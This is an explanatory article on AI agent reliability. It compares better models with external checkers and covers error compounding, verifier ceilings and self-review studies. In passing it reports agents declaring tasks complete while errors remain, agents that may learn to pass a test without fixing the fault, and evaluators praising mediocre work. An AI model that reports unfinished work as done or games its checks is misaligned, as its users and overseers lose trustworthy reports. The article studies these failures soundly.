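# Stronger models or external structure: two routes to AI agents that catch their own errors

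## What the dispute is about

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, with software around it that lets it run programs, read files and search the web. People give agents jobs that last for hours, such as fixing a fault in a large program or building a whole application. Nobody watches every step, so the agent has to catch its own errors. Agents often miss them and report a job as complete while the work still contains an error.

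Researchers and engineers disagree about how to get AI agents to catch their own errors. Some expect the problem to fade as models get stronger, hold more text in view and use better tools. Others think the problem comes from letting an agent judge its own work, so the check has to come from outside the model. A company that takes the first view builds little software around the model and waits for the next one, while a company that takes the second builds tests and reviewers that the agent cannot overrule.

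### One task, step by step

In an invented example, a shop keeps its sales in `orders.csv`, a file with 4,000 rows. The owner asks an agent for a script that adds up what each customer has spent, leaves out refunded orders, and writes the totals to a new file.

The *model* is the trained network alone. It receives and returns text but cannot open a file or run anything. The *harness*, often called a scaffold, is ordinary software that does the rest. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026), which describes a service that runs agents for customers, defines the harness as "the loop that calls Claude and routes Claude's tool calls" to the machines that carry them out (Claude is Anthropic's model).

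The harness first combines general instructions, a list of tools and the owner's request into one text. The model replies with a request to see the first five lines of the file. The harness runs that command, adds the five lines to the text and sends the whole text back. This text has a maximum length, called the *context window*, and is the only information about the task that the model has during that call. In the five lines, the status column reads either "paid" or "refunded".

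Next the model returns a script that skips every row whose status is "refunded", and the harness saves it. The agent now has a *candidate*, a complete piece of work that it could hand in. The model returns commands to run the script and show the top of the new file, and the harness executes them. No error message appears, and the names and sums look plausible. The model then returns a message that the task is complete, and the harness stops.

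Further down the file, 130 rows say "Refunded" with a capital R because they came from a different till. The script counts them as sales, so it doesn't meet the owner's second requirement, and nothing in the run revealed the error.

The *agent* is the model running inside its harness over all these steps. Its last few steps were *self-verification*, in which an agent uses tools to check its own candidate. If the model had only reread the script and approved it, without any new evidence, that would have been *self-review*.

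The shop's agent did check its work, and so do most real ones. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, ran ten models on 89 command-line tasks in a simple harness. Its instructions never mention testing, but the agents checked more than 99% of their candidates. These checks flagged 61% of the wrong candidates (the *detection rate*) and less than 10% of the correct ones (the *false-alarm rate*). The agents fixed 49% of the errors they had correctly flagged (the *repair rate*). When a check found no error, the candidate was correct only about half the time.

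How well an agent catches its own errors depends a good deal on what does the checking. In a run that Luo and colleagues reproduce, an agent had to complete a proof for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The agent ran its first attempt through the Coq compiler, which reported a failure at line 13. It changed the faulty step, and the second attempt compiled. Coq applied a standard that the agent had not written, whereas the shop's agent compared its output with an expectation it had formed from five rows. Coq and the shop's agent both count as *checkers*, a word that covers any test, program, model or person that accepts or rejects a candidate. A *sound* checker never accepts work that violates its written specification.

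### The two jobs of a harness

The harness in the shop example helped the model work by running commands and carrying the results from one step to the next. It did not check the outcome, and it stopped on the model's instruction.

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) object to this design, in which one model picks the strategy, chooses and formats each action, and judges whether the outcome is good enough. They count a check as verification only if a separate component judges the work and the controlling program enforces the verdict, rather than passing it to the model as advice it may ignore. They also want a fixed number of retries, after which the agent declines to answer and names the check it failed. For the shop, such a harness might include a small test file with refunds in several spellings, and it would not mark the run successful until the script passed.

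As models improve, the parts of a harness that help an agent work can become unnecessary sooner than the parts that check its work. *Harness design for long-running application development*, a March 2026 post by Anthropic engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran, describes removing parts of a harness as new models came out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early when its context window filled, so an older harness occasionally cleared the window and started a fresh agent with handover notes. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so Rajasekaran removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also dropped the rule that the agent build one feature at a time. Rajasekaran kept the part that checked the work, a second agent that clicked through the application looking for faults, but reduced it to a single pass at the end. It had become a waste of money on tasks the new model handled well alone, but it still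 caught real problems on harder ones.

That is one engineer's judgement from a handful of builds, so it is weak evidence of how common the pattern is. It does show that "harnesses go out of date" and "outside checks go out of date" are separate claims, which writers on both sides confuse. A model that no longer needs handover notes may still approve a faulty script, and a higher score after someone adds a better search tool is not evidence for outside checking.

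### Who holds what

The case for relying on better models comes from Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power work best in the end. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own understanding of the subject into their systems. This helped for a while and then held progress back, until search or learning at large scale produced better results. The essay predates today's agents and does not discuss checking. It warns against building in "how we think we think", and a test that only states what counts as a correct result does not obviously do that. The chess programs that Sutton praises also relied on fixed rules to tell a win from a loss.

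Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, applied the idea to harnesses in a June 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He called harnesses a good example of things that will "eventually be washed away by scale". He cited the elaborate systems that engineers had built to get something like reasoning out of GPT-4o by calling it many times. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then did better when given the plain question. Brown expected the same to happen to the harnesses that people were building around reasoning models. He said developers who benefit from a harness today should use it, but should not spend six months building something that may be obsolete by the time it is ready.

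Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, defend nearly the opposite view, which they call the "Binding Constraint Thesis". It holds that on long tasks, among leading models of similar strength, scores often vary as much or more when the harness changes and the model stays fixed (harness variance) as when the model changes and the harness stays fixed (model variance). Their reason is that a model sees only what the harness gives it and keeps nothing between steps except what the harness returns to it. A stronger model will make fewer errors, but what happens after an error depends on the feedback that the harness supplies, and "no model upgrade compensates for the absence of feedback structure". They say an experiment that varies both factors and finds a larger model variance would refute the thesis. Their own small experiment, with three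 models and three harnesses, favoured it.

The thesis is limited to models "of similar strength". Differences between such models can account for little of the variance, and the thesis leaves open whether a model from two years later would need the same harness. The thesis also covers both jobs at once, because Zhang and colleagues count supplying context, handling tools and verifying results all as harness.

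A third position concerns checking alone. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models cannot by themselves make plans that work or verify them. It proposes a loop in which the model suggests a plan, a set of outside critics tests it, and their objections go back to the model. If the critics are sound, a weak model can waste time or fail to find a plan, but no plan that violates the critics' specification gets through. The model also helps experts write the descriptions of the world that the critics rely on. In support, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4's performance collapsed when it criticised its own answers and rose when a sound checker criticised them. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the case for outside critics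 can no longer rest on this result.

These people disagree less than their slogans make it seem. Brown was mostly talking about harnesses that get a model to reason, and in the same interview he saw nothing wrong with a model calling a tool to check that a move in a game is legal before making it. They still disagree about whether a strong enough model, with access to every tool and the freedom to decide when it is finished, can become as trustworthy as an agent that faces a check it cannot overrule.

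### What "structural limit" can mean

People who answer no tend to say that a model's weakness at checking itself is structural, so making the model larger or training it more will not remove it. They can mean that the checker lacks information, that it lacks computation, or that it shares the author's errors. The shop's script illustrates all three claims, and each would need different evidence to settle.

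The agent's immediate problem in the shop was missing information. The rows with a capital R never entered its context window, and more thought about the five lines it saw would not have revealed them. But a stronger model might have asked for every distinct value in the status column before writing any code. One can test this by keeping the harness and tools fixed, changing only the model, and counting how often the agent fetches the decisive fact. If that share rises towards 100% with better models, they solve the problem, except where the agent has no way to get the fact. For example, the owner might also regard store credit as a refund but never have written this down. An outside test would miss that too, unless its author had asked the owner.

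Suppose the model can see all 4,000 rows and must say, without tools, whether the totals are right. The number of additions grows with the number of rows, but the network does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Kambhampati and colleagues build on this by suggesting a test, which is to ask a model whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms in first-order logic and see whether harder questions take it longer. No procedure can settle every such question, yet the model answers yes or no in the same time. This is a good argument against trusting an instant verdict. It weakens once the model can write thousands of tokens of working, or a ten-line program that does the sums, because the computing then grows with the problem. They anticipated part of this reply and answered that prompting a model to reason in steps changes the question.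 That may be so, but an agent that checks correctly by such means has still checked correctly. The useful experiment would give one model larger and larger computing budgets on the same set of wrong candidates. If its detection rate kept climbing, on big problems as well as small ones, the extra computing would count as a cure for missed errors.

They also doubt the common assumption, which comes from the theory of algorithms, that checking an answer is easier than producing one. If a model mostly recalls approximate answers, the difficulty of the task hardly matters, and the model will criticize work well only if its training included corrections as well as correct work. In that case, the limit comes partly from training data, which developers can change.

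Shared error is the hardest of the three to dismiss. The model assumed that refunds appear in lower case. If it also writes a test for the script, it may well fill the test with lower-case refunds, which the script handles correctly. Errors are *correlated* when author and checker go wrong on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* that asking a model again, or asking how confident it is, measures the state of the model rather than whether the answer is true. If the model learned a mistake in training, every new answer repeats it. Leniency adds to the problem. Rajasekaran found that agents praised their own mediocre work, and that a separate evaluator was also generous at first but was much easier to make strict.

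Researchers could test whether stronger models avoid this problem by comparing how often a model catches its own errors with how often it catches equally difficult errors by other authors, and checking whether the gap closes from one generation to the next. A drop in the number of errors would not be enough evidence, because a model that makes half as many mistakes but approves the same share of them has not become better at checking its own work. The same test applies to outside checkers, since a second model with similar training may make the same assumption about lower case.

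### Reliability and average score

Benchmarks usually report the share of tasks an agent gets right. *Reliability* instead measures how consistently the agent succeeds when it repeats the same task. For example, three agents might each attempt two tasks ten times.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average score | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% | 1.00 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 0.00 |
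| C | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.64 |

A and B have the same average. With A, the owner can hand over task 1 and keep task 2. With B, somebody has to check every result. The last column uses a formula from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*:

$$\text{consistency on one task} = (2p - 1)^2$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs on a task that succeed, and the table gives the measure averaged over both tasks. Agent C has $p = 0.9$ on each task, so it scores $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The measure is 1 when each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when every task succeeds half the time. An agent that fails at everything therefore also scores 1, so the score means little without the average success rate.

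Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on one set of general research tasks and one set of simulated customer service tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Their overall reliability index includes consistency, steadiness under small changes to the task, and the quality of the agent's stated confidence. Outcome consistency stayed low even for the newest models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Each set of tasks used a single harness, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of a better model. In these two settings, that effect on reliability was small.

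## How errors and imperfect checks add up over a long task

Long tasks turn small error rates into large failure rates. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right fails about four in ten 50-step tasks if every step has to be right. A check after each step can lower or raise that failure rate, and simple probability is enough to tell which.

### Success over many steps

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are also independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds at the next, the probabilities multiply:

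$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps correct}) = p^n$$

For $p = 0.99$ and $n = 50$ this comes to 0.605, or about 60%. At 69 steps it falls below one half.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives an upper bound on the chance of success. If $\varepsilon = 1 - p$ is the error rate per step, that chance is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. For small error rates, it is close to this bound, so it depends almost entirely on $\varepsilon n$, the expected number of errors. Halving a model's error rate therefore lets it do tasks twice as long with the same chance of success. On the 50-step task, halving the error rate raises the chance of success from 60% to 78%.

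In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the same rule applies to real agents, with a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person, rather than for each step. Doubling the length of a task would then square the agent's chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

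### What the independence assumption hides

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, directly tested whether success rates on single jobs multiply over a chain. They built simulated web services and gave 19 models small jobs to do, singly and in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single jobs, which predicts about 35% success on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of them. Across all the models, after some doubtful tasks were removed, the predicted success rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

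Part of the gap comes from the grading, which covered only the last job in a chain and the earlier results it depended on, so some errors did not count. Passing runs typically needed only 14 tool calls for 20 nominal jobs. The other likely cause is that failures cluster, since a model that handles the early jobs in one of these services tends to handle the later ones too.

If errors are clustered in some tasks rather than spread evenly, an agent completes more tasks at the same average error rate. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its 50-step tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It gets 99% of steps right on average and completes about 68% of the tasks. With a 99% chance of getting each step right on every task, it would complete about 60%.

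Clustering also complicates Ord's rule. In a later essay, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the constant failure rate and concluded that the risk falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves he used cannot establish this. In the example above, the runs still free of errors after 40 steps come mostly from the easy tasks, so the average risk among them has fallen even though no task has become safer. The same curve could even come from tasks that each get riskier as they go on.

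Some dependence between steps hurts the agent. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small early mistake, such as a missing filter, stays in an agent's working notes, where later steps treat it as correct. The final output can then be internally consistent but wrong. In the shop example, any report built on the customer totals would also miss the refunds.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that errors make further errors more likely. The best evidence is an experiment in which researchers put wrong outputs into a model's history and its later accuracy fell. The paper also cites a coding agent running GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. This is weaker evidence because failed edits are more common on hard tasks.

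A step can also get harder just because the task around it is longer. Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, a chain of 24 simple calculations in which each used the previous result. The model got them all right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 calculations formed the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in 573 of 800. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. An error rate measured on short tasks may therefore underestimate the rate on long ones.

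So $p^n$ can overestimate or underestimate a real agent's success, and is not a reliable forecast of it. It is still useful for comparing the effects of a better model and a better check under the same assumptions.

### Adding a check after every step

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026), a company's evaluation of its own business-analysis agent, extends the formula to an agent that checks and corrects each step before going on. The extended formula uses the detection rate $c$, the repair rate $r$, the false-alarm rate $f$, and the chance $b$ that a false alarm leads the agent to damage correct work.

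A step can end up correct in two ways. The agent may get it right at once, with probability $p$, and then it stays right unless the checker raises a false alarm and the agent breaks it, which has probability $fb$. Or the agent gets it wrong, with probability $1 - p$, and the checker catches the error and the agent repairs it, which has probability $cr$. Together these give the new chance of success per step:

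$$p' = p(1 - fb) + (1 - p)cr$$

The whole task now succeeds with probability $(p')^n$. The check helps only if it leads to more repairs than breakages:

$$(1 - p)cr > pfb$$

The table applies this to a task of 50 steps, with invented rates.

| Agent | $c$ | $r$ | $f$ | $b$ | Success per step | Success on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | – | – | – | 0.9900 | 60% |
| Stronger model with half the errors, no check | – | – | – | – | 0.9950 | 78% |
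| Weak checker | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9920 | 67% |
| Weak checker, more false alarms | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9831 | 43% |
| Strong checker | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 | – | 0.9986 | 93% |

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the weak checker leaves the agent worse off than no check. The agent takes 99 correct steps for every wrong one, so even a modest false-alarm rate creates many chances to break correct work. In this example, the check stops helping once the false-alarm rate passes about 3%.

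A stronger model lowers that threshold because it leaves fewer errors to repair. With half the errors and the other rates unchanged, the weak checker helps only if its false-alarm rate is below about 1.5%. A checker with a 2% rate would therefore improve the original model's results but worsen the stronger model's, which is a good reason to retest a harness's checks with each new model.

A checker that finds nearly every error achieves little if the agent cannot fix what it finds. If the checker catches a fraction $c$ of errors, the agent repairs a fraction $r$ of those, and there are no false alarms, the check multiplies the error rate by $1 - cr$. A product $cr$ of 0.5 therefore reduces errors as much as using a model that makes half as many. The strong checker in the table has a product of 0.855, which cuts errors by a factor of about seven. A model alone would need nearly three successive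 halvings of its error rate to match that. The weak checker's product is only 0.3, which is about what Luo and colleagues' measurements imply, although they measured whole candidates and not single steps.

Dastidar expects checks to matter more on longer chains but has no clean test of this. In the formula, the weak checker with few false alarms multiplies the odds of finishing by 1.1 at 50 steps and by 2.8 at 500. But at 500 steps, the checked agent succeeds less than 2% of the time.

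The formula also gives the agent only one chance to repair an error, straight after making it. Wang and colleagues model later repairs too. In their model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never recovers from contamination, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do. The per-step rates are also illustrative.

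Real agents often miss chances to correct their errors. In 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, Wang and colleagues traced the typical error to a point 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. These figures probably make recovery look worse than it is, since a run that repaired its error would usually have succeeded and stayed out of the sample. Another limitation is that a language model did the annotation.

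### How far to trust an acceptance

Someone who receives a candidate that passed the check wants to know how likely it is to be correct. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 candidates, of which 300 are correct and 700 are wrong. The checker accepts 90% of the correct ones (270) and 40% of the wrong ones (280). Of the 550 accepted candidates, 270 are correct, or about 49%.

In general, if $q$ is the share of candidates that are correct,

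$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{q(1 - f)}{q(1 - f) + (1 - q)(1 - c)}$$

Here $q$ is 0.3, the false-alarm rate $f$ is 0.1 and the detection rate $c$ is 0.6. The checker catches more than half of the errors and rarely rejects good work, but the work it accepts is correct only about half the time. Luo and colleagues found much the same in practice.

Either route can increase the share of accepted candidates that are correct. If a better model produced correct candidates 60% of the time instead of 30%, that share would be 77% with the same checker. If the model stayed the same but a better checker accepted only 10% of wrong candidates instead of 40%, it would be 79%.

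### Why more attempts do not raise it

A cheap alternative is to let the agent try again whenever the checker rejects a candidate, and hand in the first one that passes. Let $a$ be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and $s$ the chance that it passes at all. The agent succeeds on its first attempt with probability $a$, on its second with probability $(1 - s)a$, and so on. Over at most $N$ independent attempts these add up to

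$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1 - s)^N\right)$$

Iyengar (2026) proves this in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* as a special case of a more general formula. As $N$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and success approaches $a/s$, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. In the example, $a$ is 0.27 and $s$ is 0.55.

| Attempts allowed | Hands in correct work | Hands in wrong work | Hands in nothing |
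|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 28% | 45% |
| 2 | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| 5 | 48% | 50% | 2% |
| 10 | 49% | 51% | under 1% |

With more attempts, the agent submits work more often, but its submissions are right 49% of the time in every row. Only a checker that never accepts wrong work removes the ceiling, because then $a$ equals $s$.

When tasks differ in difficulty, extra attempts make accepted candidates less likely to be correct. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 90% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 2% correct, and the checker is the same as before. With one attempt per task, 66% of accepted candidates are correct. With unlimited attempts, the figure drops to 50%, because the agent keeps trying on the hard tasks until the checker accepts a candidate, which is usually wrong.

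Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave the first full statement of this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, originally titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They tested it on two sets of short programming problems, using each problem's original tests as the checker and a much larger hidden set of tests to decide whether a program was correct. The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs failed the hidden tests. For some models, even the accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so those models could not catch up however many attempts they made.

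When the penalty for accepting a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. The models date from 2024 or earlier and their scores are out of date, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any model whose attempts are independent. Attempts aren't independent when an agent reads the failed test and revises its work. The agent may then produce better candidates each time, or it may learn to pass the test without fixing the fault.

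### Work on the ceiling since 2024

Voting among attempts also has a limit. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that a vote settles on the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, more samples make it more likely to win. Iyengar reports that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted a set of maths problems thousands of times each, at least one attempt was right on 98% of the problems, but the majority answer was right on only about 43%.

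Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar had eight language models judge answers to maths problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. A majority vote of nine judge calls accepted 96% and 53%, which was hardly any better. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On a set of hard science questions, by contrast, using nine calls instead of one raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

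A checker that gives scores sometimes works better than one that only accepts or rejects, because the agent can submit the top candidate instead of any that passes. On the same maths problems, picking the answer with the highest combined score gave 86–93% success, against about 81% with the judges. On the science questions, this method did worse than a single judge call. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* similarly reports that a search guided by an imperfect scorer fell behind plain repeated sampling as the number of samples grew.

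The main evidence for optimism is *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), in which Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi had a model produce many answers and check them itself. Performance kept improving as they increased the number of answers and the amount of checking, which lifted Gemini 1.5 Pro past OpenAI's o1-preview on reasoning tasks. This is consistent with the ceiling, which holds for a fixed checker, because they increased the checking too. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) likewise improved the choice among candidates by using finer scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria.

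A fixed test can also catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. In Iyengar's analysis of programming problems, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that stronger models' accepted work is more trustworthy, because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. At those rates, if Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, and the tests passed all correct work, 88% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 97% of GPT-4o's.

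## Why a model misses errors in its own answer

Self-review is the cheapest check, because it needs only an extra call or two to the same model.

### Early tests of self-review

By 2023 several papers had reported that models improved their answers considerably by criticising them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated these methods without outside help, a setting they called *intrinsic self-correction*. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again. On a sample of 200 primary-school maths problems, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score hardly changed on the full set of 1,319 problems, but on multiple-choice commonsense questions it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options on those questions often looked relevant,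 and the request for a review may have pushed the model towards choosing a different option.

The earlier gains came largely from how the experiments were set up. In two of the methods Huang and colleagues examined, the software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the review once the answer was right, so the model never had a chance to spoil a correct answer. Review with the key raised GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems from 75.9% to 84.3%, but review without it lowered the score to 74.7%. A third method, tested on a writing task, put useful instructions in the feedback prompt but left them out of the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions to the first prompt, first drafts scored 82% and review lowered the score to 75%.

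A second line of work used puzzles that a short program can check. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, tested GPT-4 on 100 graph-colouring problems. The task is to give every point in a small network one of a few colours so that no two linked points match. Checking a colouring only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each link. GPT-4 solved 16 problems directly. The researchers then had it check its own colourings and try again using its own feedback, for up to 15 rounds, and only one of the 100 final answers was right. In 40 cases GPT-4 produced a correct colouring along the way, but it never recognised one as correct. It usually rejected them by claiming that two points of the same colour were linked when they were not.

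So GPT-4's main fault here was raising false alarms rather than missing errors. A follow-up by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati covered more puzzles. In Blocksworld, the solver must find a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given order. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the familiar words replaced by unrelated ones. In the Game of 24, the solver must use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers.

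| Task | Solved directly | Solved with self-review | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 93% | 96% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | over 99% | 97% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 90% | 21% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 81% | 15% |

The last two columns come from a separate test on larger sets of candidates. In graph colouring, a program had made four-fifths of those candidates. GPT-4 rejected 93% of the wrong colourings, but it rejected correct ones about as often. It accepted 30 of 500 colourings, and only 5 of those (17%) were correct, compared with 24% of the whole set, so its approval didn't indicate that a colouring was correct. On Blocksworld, it could tell good plans from bad ones fairly well, and self-review added 15 points. Even in 2024, then, the evidence showed that self-review could help, depending on the checker's error rates,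 which varied enormously between puzzles that seemed similarly difficult.

### What newer models changed

Later studies find more gains, but also many losses. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models on three sets of questions. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang also compared five prompts on the reading questions. All five lowered the average score, and the more forceful ones lowered it more.

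The change in accuracy follows from two rates. If $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, $\rho$ the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils, then

$$\Delta = (1 - a)\rho - ah$$

If a review corrects 35% of wrong answers but makes 2% of correct ones wrong, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 16.5 points. A model that starts at 95% loses a little, because it has nineteen correct answers for every wrong one. This partly explains why GPT-4 lost ground on maths problems it could nearly all solve. A better model therefore needs a more careful review to break even.

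The largest gains can also mislead. In Zhang's test, Llama-3.1-8B's score on school maths rose by 25.5 points, although the review changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones. But it started from 17%, which is very low for that model on such easy problems. The first pass may have gone badly for another reason, such as a poor prompt or too little room for working, in which case almost any second attempt would have helped.

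*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on tasks that differ in how easy they are to check. In its satisfiability task (SAT), the model must set a list of variables to true or false so that a long logical formula holds. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires reading each clause in turn. The paper also uses the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert questions with no such routine for checking answers.

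| Model and task | First answer | After self-review | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 92.7% | 14.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

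On SAT, the models repaired wrong solutions and left right ones alone, which GPT-4 could not do with graph colouring. On the exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned more than three-quarters of its few correct answers and corrected slightly more wrong ones than that, so it seems to have been guessing again. On a third benchmark, which contains many kinds of reasoning puzzle, Stav and colleagues found that self-review helped most on the puzzles that two other models had rated as easy to verify.

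Reasoning models already review their work before they answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight such models, comparing each answer a model reached within a solution with the next. Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and mostly under 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer made up between 17% and 48% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

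A high share of confirmations is not a fault in itself, because confirming a correct first answer is the right thing to do. Kang and colleagues also counted only what came after a complete answer, so if a model noticed a slip halfway through and went back, the repair counted towards the first answer. Their training experiment suggests that this matters. Training two ordinary models on worked solutions with six successive answers instead of one raised final accuracy by about 4 points, almost all of it through better first answers. Reasoning training seems to have moved much of the useful checking into the derivation, which leaves less for a later review to find. Consistent with this, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that reasoning training weakened models' ability to improve by checking their own answers.

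### Shared ignorance

The simplest explanation for a missed error is that the gap in knowledge that caused it also hides it, as with the shop's agent and the spelling of "refunded". If the agent had accidentally written that script to add up the wrong column, it might well have caught the mistake on a second reading. Self-review should therefore work better on slips than on false beliefs.

Running a task several times can help distinguish a slip from a false belief, because a slip tends to vary from run to run while a false belief comes back. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 ten times on each of a set of office tasks from banking, law and consulting. When all ten runs agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one run had the right value 74% of the time. The runs used tools, so a misleading source file could also have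 caused a shared error. A review that relies on the same false beliefs has little chance of finding the errors they cause.

However, ignorance cannot explain the graph-colouring results. The prompt listed every link, and GPT-4 knew the rule, since it stated violations in the correct form, but it misread the list. Reasoning models have shown the same fault. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) informally examined DeepSeek-R1's working and found that it included links that were not in the prompt, which sometimes led the model to declare a solvable graph impossible.

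### Authorship and context

A model may also have the knowledge to spot an error and fail to use it because the error is in its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, built an experiment to isolate this. The benchmark contains about 2,000 questions, each with a wrong answer or faulty solution attached. Some are trivial, such as a statement that 1 + 1 is 3. Others are school maths problems with an error planted in the working, or real mistakes by language models. Tsui presented each error in two ways. In one, the text appeared as the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model carried on from there. In the other, the same text appeared in the user's message, and the model replied to it. The wording of the error was identical. The measure compares how often the model ended up with the right answer:

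$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's own}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. It also raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, nearly matching that of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart.

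So these models could correct most of the errors but usually didn't begin to. Tsui traces this to training data. In five common collections of training examples for ordinary models, the typical example contained no word like "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two collections of reasoning models' output, the typical example had 30 or more. Reasoning models also had blind spots close to zero, and some were negative.

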